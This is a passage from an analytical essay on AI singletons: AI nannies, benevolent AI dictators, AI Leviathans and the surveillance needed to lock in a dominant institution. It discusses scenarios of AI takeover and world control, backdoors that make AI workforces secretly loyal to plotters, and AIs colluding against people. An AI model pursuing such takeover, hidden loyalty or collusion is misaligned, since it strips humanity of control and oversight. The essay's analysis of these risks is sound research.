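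The handover after 200 years also has problems. If people still don't know how to create a good singularity by then, Goertzel suggests launching the nanny again, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control. But the original nanny is instructed to hand the world to a more intelligent AI by the deadline, whether or not anyone has made such an AI safe, and it has a strong inhibition against changing its instructions. Its builders would need to include the possibility of an extension in its original goals, which would make the nanny less obviously temporary.

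Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, allows for a nanny that prevents the singularity permanently as well as one that only delays it. He was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had suggested that if no singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people or human-level AIs decided against it. A permanent nanny would fit that suggestion but conflict with Goertzel's earlier premise that very long restrictions on technology are undesirable.

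### A nanny built from narrow AI

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, point out that making one AI safe does not stop someone else from building a dangerous one. They count the AI Nanny, which they define as a control system that does not improve itself, among the few proposals that deal with every AI on Earth. They associate it with an outcome they call "Better now", in which civilization continues in almost its present form while AI cures diseases, slows ageing, prevents crime and makes more goods available. A benevolent superintelligence might achieve far more, but they regard "Better now" as acceptable.

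Alexey Turchin has also explored a nanny without general intelligence. He accepts the objection that a superintelligent nanny would bring back the problem of controlling a superintelligence, so he considers combining narrow AI systems, each good at a particular task such as recognizing faces, breaking codes or planning a war. An intelligence agency in a nuclear superpower could use them to gain a decisive advantage, take over the world and set up an "AI police". This force would monitor every laboratory capable of dangerous AI research for early signs of trouble, much as intelligence agencies do now but without blind spots. The new rulers could then ban advanced AI or develop it slowly.

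The agency would have to know that it was ahead, which is hard when every state hides its abilities. Turchin thinks superior intelligence-gathering could solve this. In the Second World War, for example, Allied codebreakers who read Germany's Enigma messages could infer that Germany had no machines comparable to theirs, because otherwise it would have switched to harder codes.

Turchin describes this plan as the logical course for a hypothetical rational agent, and does not recommend it. Following it could mean starting a war against the whole world with an advantage that he expects to last a year at most. A corrupt government might also use the system to keep itself in power and enrich its members. The plan reduces the danger of a machine pursuing the wrong goals because the people in charge choose them, but those people's goals may be no better. The plan also assumed that narrow AI would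 advance while general AI lagged behind. The most capable systems are now general-purpose models, so a state that followed the plan today would probably have to use the kind of AI it was trying to prevent.

### Evolution without the things people value

The nanny is supposed to govern widely only until humanity can manage without it. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom gives a reason to govern widely that might always apply. Competition could gradually replace people with agents that compete better but have none of the qualities that make life worth living.

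Suppose that people can scan their brains and run their minds as software, and that these uploads can copy themselves and exchange parts of their minds. An upload could stop doing arithmetic and buy it from a specialist company. It could hire other software to speak for it and eventually to make its personal decisions. More efficient rivals would outcompete uploads that preferred to do these things themselves. The most efficient arrangements of mental parts might not be conscious at all. The result could be a rich and technologically brilliant society with no conscious beings to enjoy it. In a second scenario, the workers remain conscious but spend their whole lives on repetitive drudgery because that is the work that pays.

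Bostrom calls agents *eudaemonic* (from the Greek for flourishing) if they keep their consciousness and their interest in things such as love, humour, art and games. The *fitness function* relates an agent's traits to its success in surviving and multiplying. It depends on laws and social attitudes as well as nature, so a society can change it.

Bostrom thinks competition could threaten art and humour, even though they developed under natural selection, because human beings are currently out of balance with their environment. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate constantly to sperm banks, and hardly anyone does. Human beings also reproduce slowly, which has allowed the economy to grow faster than the population and raise average incomes. Uploads could double their numbers in days. If they all had a guaranteed income and could copy themselves freely, the scheme would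 soon go bankrupt, and competition for resources could push incomes down to subsistence. Even a civilization expanding into space at the speed of light could not gain resources as fast as such a population could grow.

Bostrom doubts that play and art would survive as costly signals, which show off an agent's hidden qualities as a peacock's tail does. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which uploads would not need. An auditor could also inspect an agent directly and certify its abilities, using fewer resources than the agent would need to demonstrate them with a poem. Some costly signals are also worthless in themselves, such as the public destruction of property in the status contests of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest.

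### Bans and taxes

One remedy would be to stop such competitors from appearing. Bostrom thinks advanced technology could prevent almost all copying errors, but new types of agent could still arise when minds learn, grow, enhance themselves or combine parts in new ways. Preventing this might require a completely static society that forbade personal experiment and social change. The ban would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to compete. Laws against especially dangerous AIs could help, but he thinks they would not be enough.

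He therefore recommends changing the fitness function so that eudaemonic agents can thrive in at least part of the economy. Banning uploads from hiring out their mental work would be expensive, since much of that work would be useful. Taxing the work and subsidizing eudaemonic minds would be cheaper. Their competitors could remain, and robots without feelings could own property and benefit everyone if they increased the total resources available to eudaemonic agents.

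An example with invented numbers shows how the tax would work. Suppose eudaemonic agents start with 99 percent of the world's wealth and increase it by 4 percent a year, because they spend some of their income on music and friends. Their competitors start with 1 percent, spend nothing on these and grow by 6 percent. After *t* years, the ratio of the competitors' wealth to that of the eudaemonic agents is (1/99) × (1.06/1.04)^*t*, so the two groups are equally wealthy after about 241 years. If the regime taxes a third of the competitors' gains and spends the money on something that favours neither side, their growth falls to 4 percent and the shares stop changing.

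| Year | Eudaemonic share with no tax | With a tax from the start | With a tax from year 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 100 | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| 250 | 46% | 99% | 46% |
| 500 | under 1% | 99% | 46% |

The late tax stops the decline but does not reverse it. The eudaemonic agents would need the tax revenue as a subsidy to recover. This subsidy would at first raise their growth to about 6.4 percent.

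Without a tax, the eudaemonic agents in this example keep getting richer even as their share collapses. Bostrom would still consider this a disaster, because the competitors would be using space, sunlight and matter that could have gone to more meaningful purposes. He also doubts that the eudaemonic agents could protect their property forever.

A free market may not solve the problem, even though people who value eudaemonic lives can pay for them. Powerful competitors might rob the eudaemonic agents, openly or by influencing governments, and would have an advantage in claiming unowned resources. Some eudaemonic agents or their descendants might also lose interest in everything except competing. Finally, the survival of a eudaemonic population is a public good. Millions of people may want it, but each can leave the expense to the others, so too few pay.

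### Why the tax needs a singleton

If one country taxes its most competitive agents, they can move to a country that doesn't. In the example, they would again grow by 6 percent a year while the country they left grew by about 4. Even if they started with 1 percent of the world's wealth, their new home would overtake the old one in about 241 years. Bostrom concludes that selection would start again at the level of countries. Those that protected eudaemonic lives would shrink, disappear or abandon the policy, and some might abandon it early because they foresaw this outcome. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it could maintain the policy indefinitely.

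In a war, some eudaemonic agents might bargain their way into the winning alliance. If advanced minds could make permanent commitments, the other members could never betray these agents. But a permanent alliance that enforced basic laws on all its members would be a kind of singleton, and Bostrom would prefer to create one without a war.

He adds that, to be stable, a singleton must have no external rivals and must also regulate its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge to its constitution can arise. This would presumably involve separate tax codes for different kinds of agent, and perhaps a ban on creating the most dangerous kinds. A singleton that did nothing but prevent every invasion and every rival superintelligence could still be unstable, because its most competitive subjects might acquire almost everything by lawful and peaceful means, and then have both the power and the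 motive to replace it.

Yet Bostrom thinks this same regime could be minimalist and intervene late. The two claims are compatible if "minimalist" describes what ordinary people notice. A poet, for example, might never notice a tax on hiring out mental work. But the regime would still make decisions about taxation, property, reproduction and the kinds of mind that may exist. Under the definition of scope used here, that is much more than a minimal singleton does.

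The tax collectors would also have to know which agents are eudaemonic. This would require telling whether a mind is conscious and whether it enjoys music for its own sake, and every agent would have an incentive to fake both. A regime that could not inspect minds reliably might end up subsidizing agents that only pretend to be eudaemonic.

Late intervention is also harder. By year 250 in the example, the regime would have to impose its tax on agents who owned more than half of the world's wealth. By year 500, they would own over 99 percent. To keep the option of intervening, a regime with few rules would have to grow in strength as fast as its most competitive subjects. It would probably do better to start with a small tax than to wait for a crisis.

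In space the regime might have to go further. Bostrom suggests giving all colonists a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and requiring them to pass that desire on to their descendants. Alternatively, the singleton could postpone most colonization until it had the technology to ensure its own stability. The first option would involve shaping the character of every colonist, even if the laws were few.

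Bostrom presents all this as conditional. He argues that nobody has good grounds for confidence that evolution isn't heading towards either of his bad outcomes, but he does not claim that it is. He also warns that a singleton could increase other risks, including that of an oppressive regime becoming global and permanent.

### Other ways to restrain competition

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, examines a similar danger he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Thousands of years later nearly everyone was a farmer, although no one had chosen this outcome.

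Recent history looks less harsh. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make them less competitive. Assadi suspects that this freedom to make inefficient choices may be temporary. People now live far above subsistence, so they can survive some inefficiency. Technology also changes so fast that the practices best suited to one period have little time to spread before the next begins. If growth and invention slow, competition could become decisive again.

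Besides a world government, Assadi identifies two conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. States might coordinate well enough to forbid practices that none of them wanted, or defence might become so much stronger than attack that each community could ignore its rivals. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions fail, its probability is at least the probability that they all fail. For example, if there is a 50 percent chance that no world government forms, a 50 percent chance that strong coordination then fails too, and a 50 percent chance that defence is then also too weak, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5 percent.

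Strong coordination may not be an exception to Bostrom's conclusion, since he would count a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton. Strong defences would be an exception, because they could protect eudaemonic communities without any authority above them. But these defences would not stop more competitive agents from taking unclaimed resources, so the eudaemonic share of the universe could still become very small. Whether this would be a disaster depends on how much the lost share matters compared with the communities that survive. Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be, and notes that efforts to prevent one might fail or create serious new risks.

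### The benevolent dictator

Tegmark's benevolent dictator would not need taxes to steer society. In Conn's summary, everybody knows that this AI is in charge, and most people are glad. In Tegmark's story, its programmers gave it the task of finding out what a human utopia would be like and creating one. It studied human behaviour, brains and genes, and arrived at a subtle idea of flourishing that includes variety.

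The AI therefore divides the Earth into sectors, each free to make its own laws under a few global rules. A religious person can live in a sector that strictly enforces their religion's rules. Someone else might spend a week learning physics in the knowledge sector, a weekend in the hedonistic sector and a few days at a beach resort in the wildlife sector. The global rules forbid harming others, making weapons, evading surveillance and trying to create a rival superintelligence. The AI has eliminated poverty, disease, crime and hangovers.

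These global bans are similar to a night watchman's rules. The regime is maximal because the AI also designed the sectors and supplies what people need, and the sectors make their own laws only with its permission. Such a dictator might allow more variety than many national governments do.

The case for the dictator is mainly about welfare. A watchman would have to tolerate a great deal of misery as long as it threatened neither peace nor civilization, while the dictator could end it directly. Nobody can leave a singleton, but the dictator could also let the inhabitants of a badly run sector move to a better one.

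Even so, Tegmark expects many people to be dissatisfied. Some would resent the surveillance or the ban on weapons. Others would find their lives shallow, or would want more children than the AI allowed. A limit on births would be hard to avoid, because a population that can grow without limit will eventually exhaust whatever the regime can provide. Bostrom makes this point about guaranteed incomes, but it applies to any regime that promises comfort to everyone. The broadest complaint is that people would have no say in their collective future, since they could choose which sector to live in but not whether to live under the dictator.

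Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, considers this loss of control disastrous even if the AI is perfectly kind. Sparrow applies Pettit's republican view of freedom, on which people with a master are unfree however lenient the master is. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky once said that people might be lucky if intelligent machines kept them as pets. On Pettit's view, people under a friendly superintelligence would be unfree, like the pets of a kind owner.

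Religious believers might object that, by Sparrow's argument, an all-powerful and loving God would also make people unfree, which many people do not consider a disaster. The argument also counts against narrow rule. Anyone who cares only about avoiding domination has little reason to prefer a watchman to a dictator if the watchman has the capacity to control everything. The watchman's restraint matters to people who also value making their own everyday decisions.

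Another of Tegmark's imagined AIs, the "protector god", tries to avoid the complaint by hiding. In Conn's account, it maximizes happiness but intervenes only in ways that let people feel in control of their destiny, and many of them doubt that it exists. This might remove the resentment without giving anyone more control, and people who don't know they have a ruler can't ask it to change its decisions.

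A wide ruler needs correct values on many more subjects than a narrow one. Foolish ideas about marriage would do little harm in an AI that only provided security, but could spoil millions of marriages if the AI governed family life too. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that an AI's ethics should ideally improve on current morality, as current morality improves on that of earlier societies that practised slavery. The computer scientist Ernest Davis would feel safer with an AI that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out its own. A dictator with the morality of 1700 might have kept slavery for ever, but Davis is right that an old morality is more predictable, because people at least know what its mistakes were.

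Human autocrats provide little evidence for benevolent dictatorship. The economist William Easterly finds no good evidence that benevolent autocrats produce faster economic growth, since individual leaders generally have no measurable effect on it. A superintelligence might govern far better than any human autocrat, but it would lack a motive that sometimes restrains them. Mancur Olson, another economist, compared the better sort of dictator to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle because he profits from them. An AI with robots to do its work would gain nothing from healthy and productive subjects, so its benevolence would have to come entirely from its goals.

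## The case that no single power stays on top

The cases for narrow and wide rule both assume that a singleton, once established, could stay in power. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He added that it might then last for ever, if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge. Sceptics doubt this for several reasons, some of which apply mainly to a regime that tries to run everything and others to one that runs very little.

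### Parts with aims of their own

In *God Hates Singletons*, published in Palladium, editor-at-large Wolf Tivy argues that any agent that takes over the world will break up. A ruler on that scale has to delegate. An intelligence service, an army and a profitable industry need different things to do their work, so their practical interests conflict even if they agree on ultimate values. Uncertainty creates further divisions. A superintelligence that doesn't know whether to rely on something like factories or on self-replicating nanotechnology may have to build both and compare them, and the two systems will then compete for space and materials.

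Ordinary states contain similar divisions, but outside enemies give their factions a reason to cooperate. A singleton has no such enemies, so Tivy expects each part to seek independence from the others, and occasional wars to destroy any values that don't help win them. A superintelligent dictator would not escape the problem, because either the parts would learn to evade him or he would internalize so much of their conflict that he could no longer act coherently.

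In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) gives a milder example. In 2010 the US Department of Agriculture ran a campaign urging Americans to eat more cheese, while the Food and Drug Administration was urging them to eat less saturated fat. Hendrycks thinks an AI that delegates work to other AIs could have the same problem. Dividing a goal into tasks can distort it, and the agents carrying out the tasks may also try to preserve themselves or gain influence.

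The best reply comes from *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation that is otherwise sceptical about singletons. Wu accepts that human organizations become less efficient as they grow, because members pursue their own interests and help one another hide it. But Wu thinks all the parts of an AI can share the goals of the whole, so betrayal will never happen. "Never" is too strong, given Hendrycks's point about delegation. Still, copies of one AI would have no families or careers to protect, so they would lack many of the motives that divide human officials.

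Tivy also appeals to mathematics. Researchers had hoped to design agents that could read one another's code and prove that they would cooperate. Gödel's incompleteness theorems and related results limit what a formal system can prove about itself, and the search for provably stable agents failed. However, the lack of a proof that a system is stable does not show that it is unstable. Löb's theorem, one of the results Tivy lists, even implies that two programs will cooperate in the simple case where each does so only when it can prove that the other will.

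Rivalry between a singleton's parts would also have to become severe before it ended the singleton. The cheese campaign, for example, did not endanger the American government. A part that rebelled would face all the loyal parts together, which could deter it much as a foreign enemy would. A singleton that rules widely is more exposed to rivalry because it needs more parts and puts more of them in charge of something valuable. A minimal singleton would have fewer parts, but most of them would handle weapons or intelligence, so a single quarrel could be more serious.

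### Knowledge that the centre lacks

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could direct a whole economy. Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* answered that no board could have that information. As Acemoglu (2023) summarizes the argument, no central authority can adequately collect and process knowledge scattered in incomplete pieces. A shipper knows which vehicle will make a journey half empty, and a shopkeeper knows what the regulars like. Much of this knowledge is out of date within hours, and the people who have it often can't put it into words.

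The argument is still current in the AI industry. The company Thinking Machines blamed the failure of central planning on the nature of such knowledge, not on a lack of intelligence, in a statement that the blogger DBx (2026) quotes from the *Wall Street Journal*.

In the strongest reply, *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI turns local skill into data that can be sent elsewhere and greatly increases how much information one decision-maker can handle. Even simple software has moved decisions to the centre. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples.

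Their model has a headquarters and *N* similar local managers, each working with one asset, such as a café. If the managers' knowledge cannot leave their heads, it is better for them to own the cafés. If it can, the outcome depends on three things. The first is *K*, the number of cafés headquarters can keep track of at once. The second, *λ*, is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on a manager's extra effort. The third, *α*, is the share of the uncoordinated return that a manager could get without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to produce more if

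*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 cafés and *α* is 0.5. If headquarters can keep track of only ten, coordination has to multiply returns by about 15 to guarantee that central ownership is better. If it can keep track of all 100, a factor of about 1.5 is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local. AI may have little data on rare situations, and a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. Nobody can foresee every contingency, and AI agents may create new ones. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, argues that AI could also move knowledge away from the centre. A chain's headquarters has unspoken skills of its own, such as in marketing and supply, and a café owner who got them from an AI might no longer need the chain. Goldfarb also questions whether a model of a firm supports conclusions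 about whole economies.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* makes the deeper objection that some economic knowledge does not exist until somebody takes a risk and creates it. Before Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its surveys consistently found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People came to want one partly because it existed, so no amount of earlier data could have revealed the demand. This is a good argument against calculating everything in advance, but a central ruler could also launch products and see what happened, or let other people do so. Zou's *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* argues that AI strengthens the case for certain kinds of planning but does not refute Hayek's argument.

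Hayek's argument concerns waste and doesn't directly show that an ignorant regime would lose power. A wasteful government can last a long time. The Soviet Union ran a planned economy for about six decades, and its inefficiency was dangerous partly because it had richer rivals, which a singleton would not have. A singleton might still provoke a revolt by making people poor, and bad information might keep it from seeing the revolt coming.

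The knowledge argument therefore weighs mainly against a maximal singleton, especially one that makes every decision itself. A maximal singleton that left shops and prices to the market, and kept only the right to overrule them, would avoid much of the problem. A minimal singleton needs to know what people are building, though not what they want to buy, and anyone building a rival will try to hide it.

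### Rivals in hiding

Wu writes mainly about a world of several powerful AIs with different goals, none of which can destroy or control the others, and doubts that the first superintelligence would necessarily prevent such a world. If a small team can build a self-improving AI from a few basic principles, many teams may do so in secret, and the leader can't disable projects it has never heard of. Its rivals also have an easier task, because they only need enough power to resist it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the United States did not test the first atomic bomb until July 1945, and even then the bomb did not give it control of the world. Progress at the frontier may also slow and let others catch up.

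Most of these arguments describe a race that nobody has won yet. An established singleton could inspect laboratories, ration computer chips and forbid research, which the United States could not do to the Soviet Union in 1945. Wu also makes only the modest claim that competition among AIs could last for a significant time.

Wu estimates that the 2016 version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, used more than 164,000 watts, while a human brain uses about 20. Wu takes this as a sign that energy needs would slow a leading AI down. But those needs may also help a singleton, because they would make a rival harder to hide, at least until someone could build a dangerous AI that used much less power. Bostrom notes that encryption, by contrast, might make it harder for strongly centralized singletons to form, and it would presumably also help conspirators against one that already existed.

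Hidden rivals are mainly a problem for a minimal singleton. It leaves universities, factories and private computers in other hands, so a rival has more places to grow and more people free to work on it. A maximal singleton already supervises these places for other reasons. The difference shrinks if the minimal singleton has an enormous capacity to observe, as Yudkowsky's Sysop does. Without that capacity, it could lose its position without losing a war, because once a rival could defend itself, the world would have two independent powers and no singleton.

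### Decay without competitors

Bostrom's main worry about singletons is that a bad one would have no neighbours to overtake, inspire or invade it. He also lists two other drawbacks, which are extra layers of bureaucracy and the danger of trying to create a singleton by force while other powers can still fight back.

In Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson adds that a world government might slowly decay. His clearest example of such decay is large computer programs. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, their haphazard changes make its parts depend on one another. Each new change then takes more work, until the owners discard the program and write another from scratch. Legal systems also become more tangled with age, older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. By contrast, biospheres and industries with many competing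 firms seem to keep improving even as their members decay. Hanson asks which group a world government would belong to. He also suggests that weaker outside competition would leave it freer to fight over spoils, suppress dissent and entrench itself.

But a decaying singleton might stay in power for centuries if it allowed no replacement. An old program disappears because somebody writes a new one, and a bad firm loses customers because they can go elsewhere. Decay would threaten the singleton's position only if it reached the people or machines that detect and stop challengers.

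Hanson accepts part of this reply. In Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, he expects world governments of existing kinds to be short-lived, because governments seem to become less competent and less accountable at larger scales, but a better form of government might last far longer. He has in mind his own proposal, futarchy, in which people choose measurable goals and use betting markets to pick the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy whose goals were to preserve itself and please its residents might be very good at stopping rivals while its civilization declined. Overcoming Bias' *Dangers of Competent Governance* adds that past societies may have had so much useful competition partly because their governments were weak.

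Competition does not always correct mistakes in ways people would want. Assadi points out that it spread farming although nobody had chosen that outcome. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could also keep some competition inside its borders by letting provinces try different laws and copying those that worked. But the singleton would still choose which laws to copy, and no successful province could replace it.

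Losing outside correction is worse under wide rule, because a single mistake about medicine or schooling could affect everyone. Under a minimal singleton, countries could still learn from one another in these areas and compete for citizens. Hanson's closing question, whether it would be enough to keep global systems very simple and modular, also points towards narrow rule. Yet even a minimal singleton would have no competitor at its own job. If its methods of detecting threats became outdated, nobody else would be allowed to show it a better system.

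### Coups in the winning state

A state could defeat every foreign rival and then lose control of its own AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* raises this possibility for any state that wins an AI race, especially a democracy. Whoever controls a superintelligence could subvert every existing political and military authority, which makes possible what the paper calls "snap coups". An engineer or a foreign hacker might insert a backdoor that made the AI obey them. If a whole AI workforce were copied from a few compromised systems, every copy could have the same secret loyalty. Even without a coup, the group in charge might be powerful enough to ignore courts and voters.

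These are serious dangers, but a successful coup would not necessarily end a singleton. If the plotters took control of the whole system at once, the world would still have a single supreme agency, with different people in charge. A coup that only half succeeded could end it by leaving two factions, each with its own AI. The founders could reduce the risk of a coup by letting several parties inspect the system and by dividing control among them, though each division would create parts that might come into conflict.

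A maximal singleton would probably be at greater risk of capture, because its captors would inherit working control over courts, payrolls and schools. The captors of a minimal singleton would have to build that control themselves, though its weapons and surveillance would give them a very good start.

### AIs that police one another

Hendrycks describes a world in which no single AI has to be trustworthy, because the others can restrain it. He models it on what the anthropologist Christopher Boehm called a reverse dominance hierarchy. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male eats first and mates with whichever females he chooses. Humans often band together against anyone who tries to do the same, and weapons help because a weak person with a pistol can defeat a strong one.

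Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. Many AIs with different goals, along with people who consent, would delegate power to a collective in return for protection and order. If one AI tried to seize too much power, the others would act together to stop it. Wu imagines a similar arrangement in which people and AIs agree on rules in advance and the AIs punish or even eliminate any system that breaks them.

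The Leviathan works only while no member is stronger than all the others combined, so none can have more than half of the total power. Hendrycks warns that power is often highly concentrated. If the strongest AI starts with 20 percent of all power and grows by 10 percent a year while the others grow by 5 percent, it will have half after about 30 years without attacking anyone. The Leviathan would therefore have to limit its members' peaceful growth as well as their aggression, much as Bostrom's singleton would have to tax its most competitive subjects. There is also no guarantee that a weapon would exist that works against a very robust AI as a pistol works against a strong man.

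The AIs might also collude against people. Hendrycks would try to prevent this by making AIs depend on people, as corals and the algae inside them depend on each other. He admits that people have little to offer advanced AIs and that AIs would be more efficient without people, so competition would work against this dependence. He still considers it plausible that a group of AIs with different goals would be less risky than a single powerful one.

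Whether this is an alternative to a singleton depends on how tightly the group is organized. Bostrom's broad definition does not require one mind or one ruler, so a Leviathan that covered every powerful AI, made common rules and could defeat any member would qualify. It would be a minimal singleton if it did nothing except stop takeovers and threats to civilization. Wu's system of rules would also qualify, because its AIs can together control any one of them, even though no single AI can control the others.

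A looser group would be a real alternative. Its members might form a new alliance whenever one of them became too strong and otherwise go their own ways, as European states did for centuries. The group would have no standing agency at the top, so it would not be a singleton. Between alliances, though, nobody would be there to stop the members from racing to build better weapons, and the European states fought one another repeatedly.

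The tightly organized Leviathan can end such races, but Tivy's argument about splitting applies especially to it, because its members have different goals from the start and each may keep enough power to resist for a while. If two members, each with 35 percent of the power, fell out, the outcome would depend on which side the holders of the remaining 30 percent joined, and no single power would be on top until they chose.

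## What a dominant regime has to control

Hidden rivals, internal conflict and coups could each end a singleton, so how much it has to control depends on how easily it can stop them. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) try to estimate the least and the most it might need to control. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let an institution keep its goals and its power for millions of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their argument needs only large numbers of machines at about the human level, so they don't assume superintelligence.

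### The dominant institution

They describe a *dominant institution* with uncontested military and economic power. It can produce any number of AI agents that stay loyal to it, and it tries to survive and keep its power of coercion for as long as possible. Whether anyone could build such loyal agents is a separate problem. They argue that nobody on Earth could overthrow such an institution.

Ordinary rulers depend on people. If soldiers refuse to shoot and engineers walk out of the power stations, a government can fall within days. A dominant institution could give all of these jobs to its own machines, along with the mining and manufacturing that keep the machines running. To harm it, people would then have to act against it rather than just refuse to work, and it would have enough machines under its control to watch for that.

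This argument covers only revolts. A population that could not revolt might still be able to change the system by voting, if the institution's goals included respecting the result.

In principle, the institution could replace the whole population with loyal machines, leaving nobody to rebel. Finnveden and colleagues regard this as far more than stability requires. As a milder upper bound, they suggest assigning each person a loyal AI that watches them constantly. This would work at least as well as having a loyal human follow each person around.

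The watchers would sometimes make mistakes, but a serious attempt to bring down the institution would probably take many steps, and they could notice it at any of them. If the watchers miss each step independently with probability *q*, a plot with *k* steps goes unnoticed with probability *q*^*k*. Watchers who missed half of all steps would still catch all but about one in a thousand ten-step plots. The misses may not be independent, though. If all the watchers are copies of one system, they probably share its blind spots, and a plotter who finds one could use it at every step. The institution would not notice these misses, so it could not learn from them as it could from the mistakes it did notice.

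Disloyal AIs would be harder to watch than people, because a guard with human-level ability might not understand what a much more capable machine was doing, or why. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that the institution might have to stay at the frontier of AI technology, possibly by banning any AI better than its own. Even a regime that could watch everyone would therefore need the one rule Tegmark's gatekeeper enforces.

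### What it would cost to watch everyone

In 2022, Amazon charged about $10 an hour to rent eight A100s, which are Nvidia AI chips. Together, the eight chips can do between 10^15 and 10^16 calculations a second, which Finnveden and colleagues think is probably similar to or greater than what a human brain does. At $10 an hour, running one AI watcher on eight chips all year would cost $87,600, and running one for each of 8.2 billion people would cost about $720 trillion a year.

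The world produces very roughly $120 trillion in goods and services a year. The price of computation has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, and the table applies both ends of that range to the 2022 price.

| Share of people under watch | Price of computing | Cost per year | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2022 price | $720 trillion | 600% |
| Everyone | After a 6-fold fall | $120 trillion | 100% |
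| Everyone | After a 300-fold fall | $2.4 trillion | 2% |
| One person in 10,000 | 2022 price | $72 billion | 0.06% |

After a decade at the slow rate, constant surveillance would still cost as much as the world's entire economic output, but after a decade at the fast rate it would cost somewhat less than governments now spend on their armed forces.

Watching one person in 10,000, the cheapest option in the table, is already affordable. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the AI company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. This option would cost less than twice that annual rate and need 820,000 AI watchers. When Finnveden and colleagues wrote, they thought the world's chips could already run a few million AIs of this size.

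The estimate leaves out several things, some of which would raise the cost. It covers computing but not cameras, microphones, data links, or the police or robots who would act on a warning. It also assumes fixed prices, but watching everyone would take about 66 billion A100s, and an order that large would push up the price of both chips and electricity. A human brain might do more computation than the estimate allows. The estimate also covers only people, and the regime might have to watch a large number of disloyal AIs as well.

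Accounting for other omitted factors would lower the estimate. People sleep for about a third of the day, and one watcher could presumably monitor a whole dormitory. AGI might also make the world much richer and computing much cheaper.

The argument can also be made without prices. Finnveden and colleagues expect a future with far more AI systems than people. If there were 100 human-level AIs for every person, and the institution controlled nearly all of them, assigning one to watch each person would take about 1 percent of its workforce. This seems more convincing than extrapolating a price from 2022, if such an economy arrives. Until it does, no regime could afford the upper bound.

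### Three things to control

Finnveden and colleagues suspect that a dominant institution could manage with far less control than this. They call their lower bound more speculative, because it is easier to show that control is possible than to guess the minimum. The institution might be able to leave some essential jobs to imperfectly loyal machines under light supervision, or to several separate services unlikely to fail at once. Beyond that, it would need to control escape from its territory, access to military capabilities and possibly the spread of some ideas.

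The institution would have to control defensive military capabilities as well as offensive ones, because a group it could no longer coerce would be outside its rule. Such defences would be difficult to build and easy to detect, given how far ahead the institution would start. A group could instead try to destroy the institution, but the destruction would have to be worldwide because the institution could keep copies of everything important all over the world. Preventing such an attack might take extensive surveillance. Finnveden and colleagues point out that any civilization that wanted to avoid imminent destruction would have to deal with weapons this powerful, so they don't count the surveillance as an extra burden of keeping one institution in power.

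Escape matters because people who left for an unclaimed part of space could build a civilization that eventually threatened the institution. This risk would end once the institution had claimed all the space that anyone could reach. It might still meet an alien civilization as powerful as itself, but according to the models that Finnveden and colleagues rely on, such a meeting is billions of years away.

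They think the institution probably would not have to control ideas. Human dictators censor newspapers partly because their own soldiers and officials read them. If all of a regime's essential supporters were loyal machines, it could let everyone else say and believe what they liked.

There are two exceptions. Some AIs might stay loyal only if they never came across certain arguments, so the regime would have to stop those arguments from becoming common. Finnveden and colleagues consider this unlikely. A regime might also deliberately use a less capable kind of AI because its goals were more stable. It would then have to hold back everyone else's technology, because anyone who developed a more capable kind would threaten it.

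The whole list is close to the mandate of a minimal singleton, and it doesn't include taxes, schools or marriage. But another passage in *AGI and Lock-in* adds that the institution should prevent anyone from building a competing institution of similar economic or military strength. Preventing economic rivals could greatly expand that mandate.

Suppose the institution and its loyal agents own 60 percent of the world's wealth and increase it by 4 percent a year, while everyone else's wealth grows by 6 percent. After about 21 years the two sides will be equally rich, even if nobody breaks a law or builds a weapon. The institution will then have lost the economic dominance that the argument assumes. To keep it, the institution would have to grow as fast as its most successful subjects or restrain them through something like Bostrom's taxation of competitive agents. It might be enough to stay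 ahead in a few things, such as chips, energy and robots, but even that would be an industrial policy, which few people would expect from a night-watchman state.

### Narrow bans and wide observation

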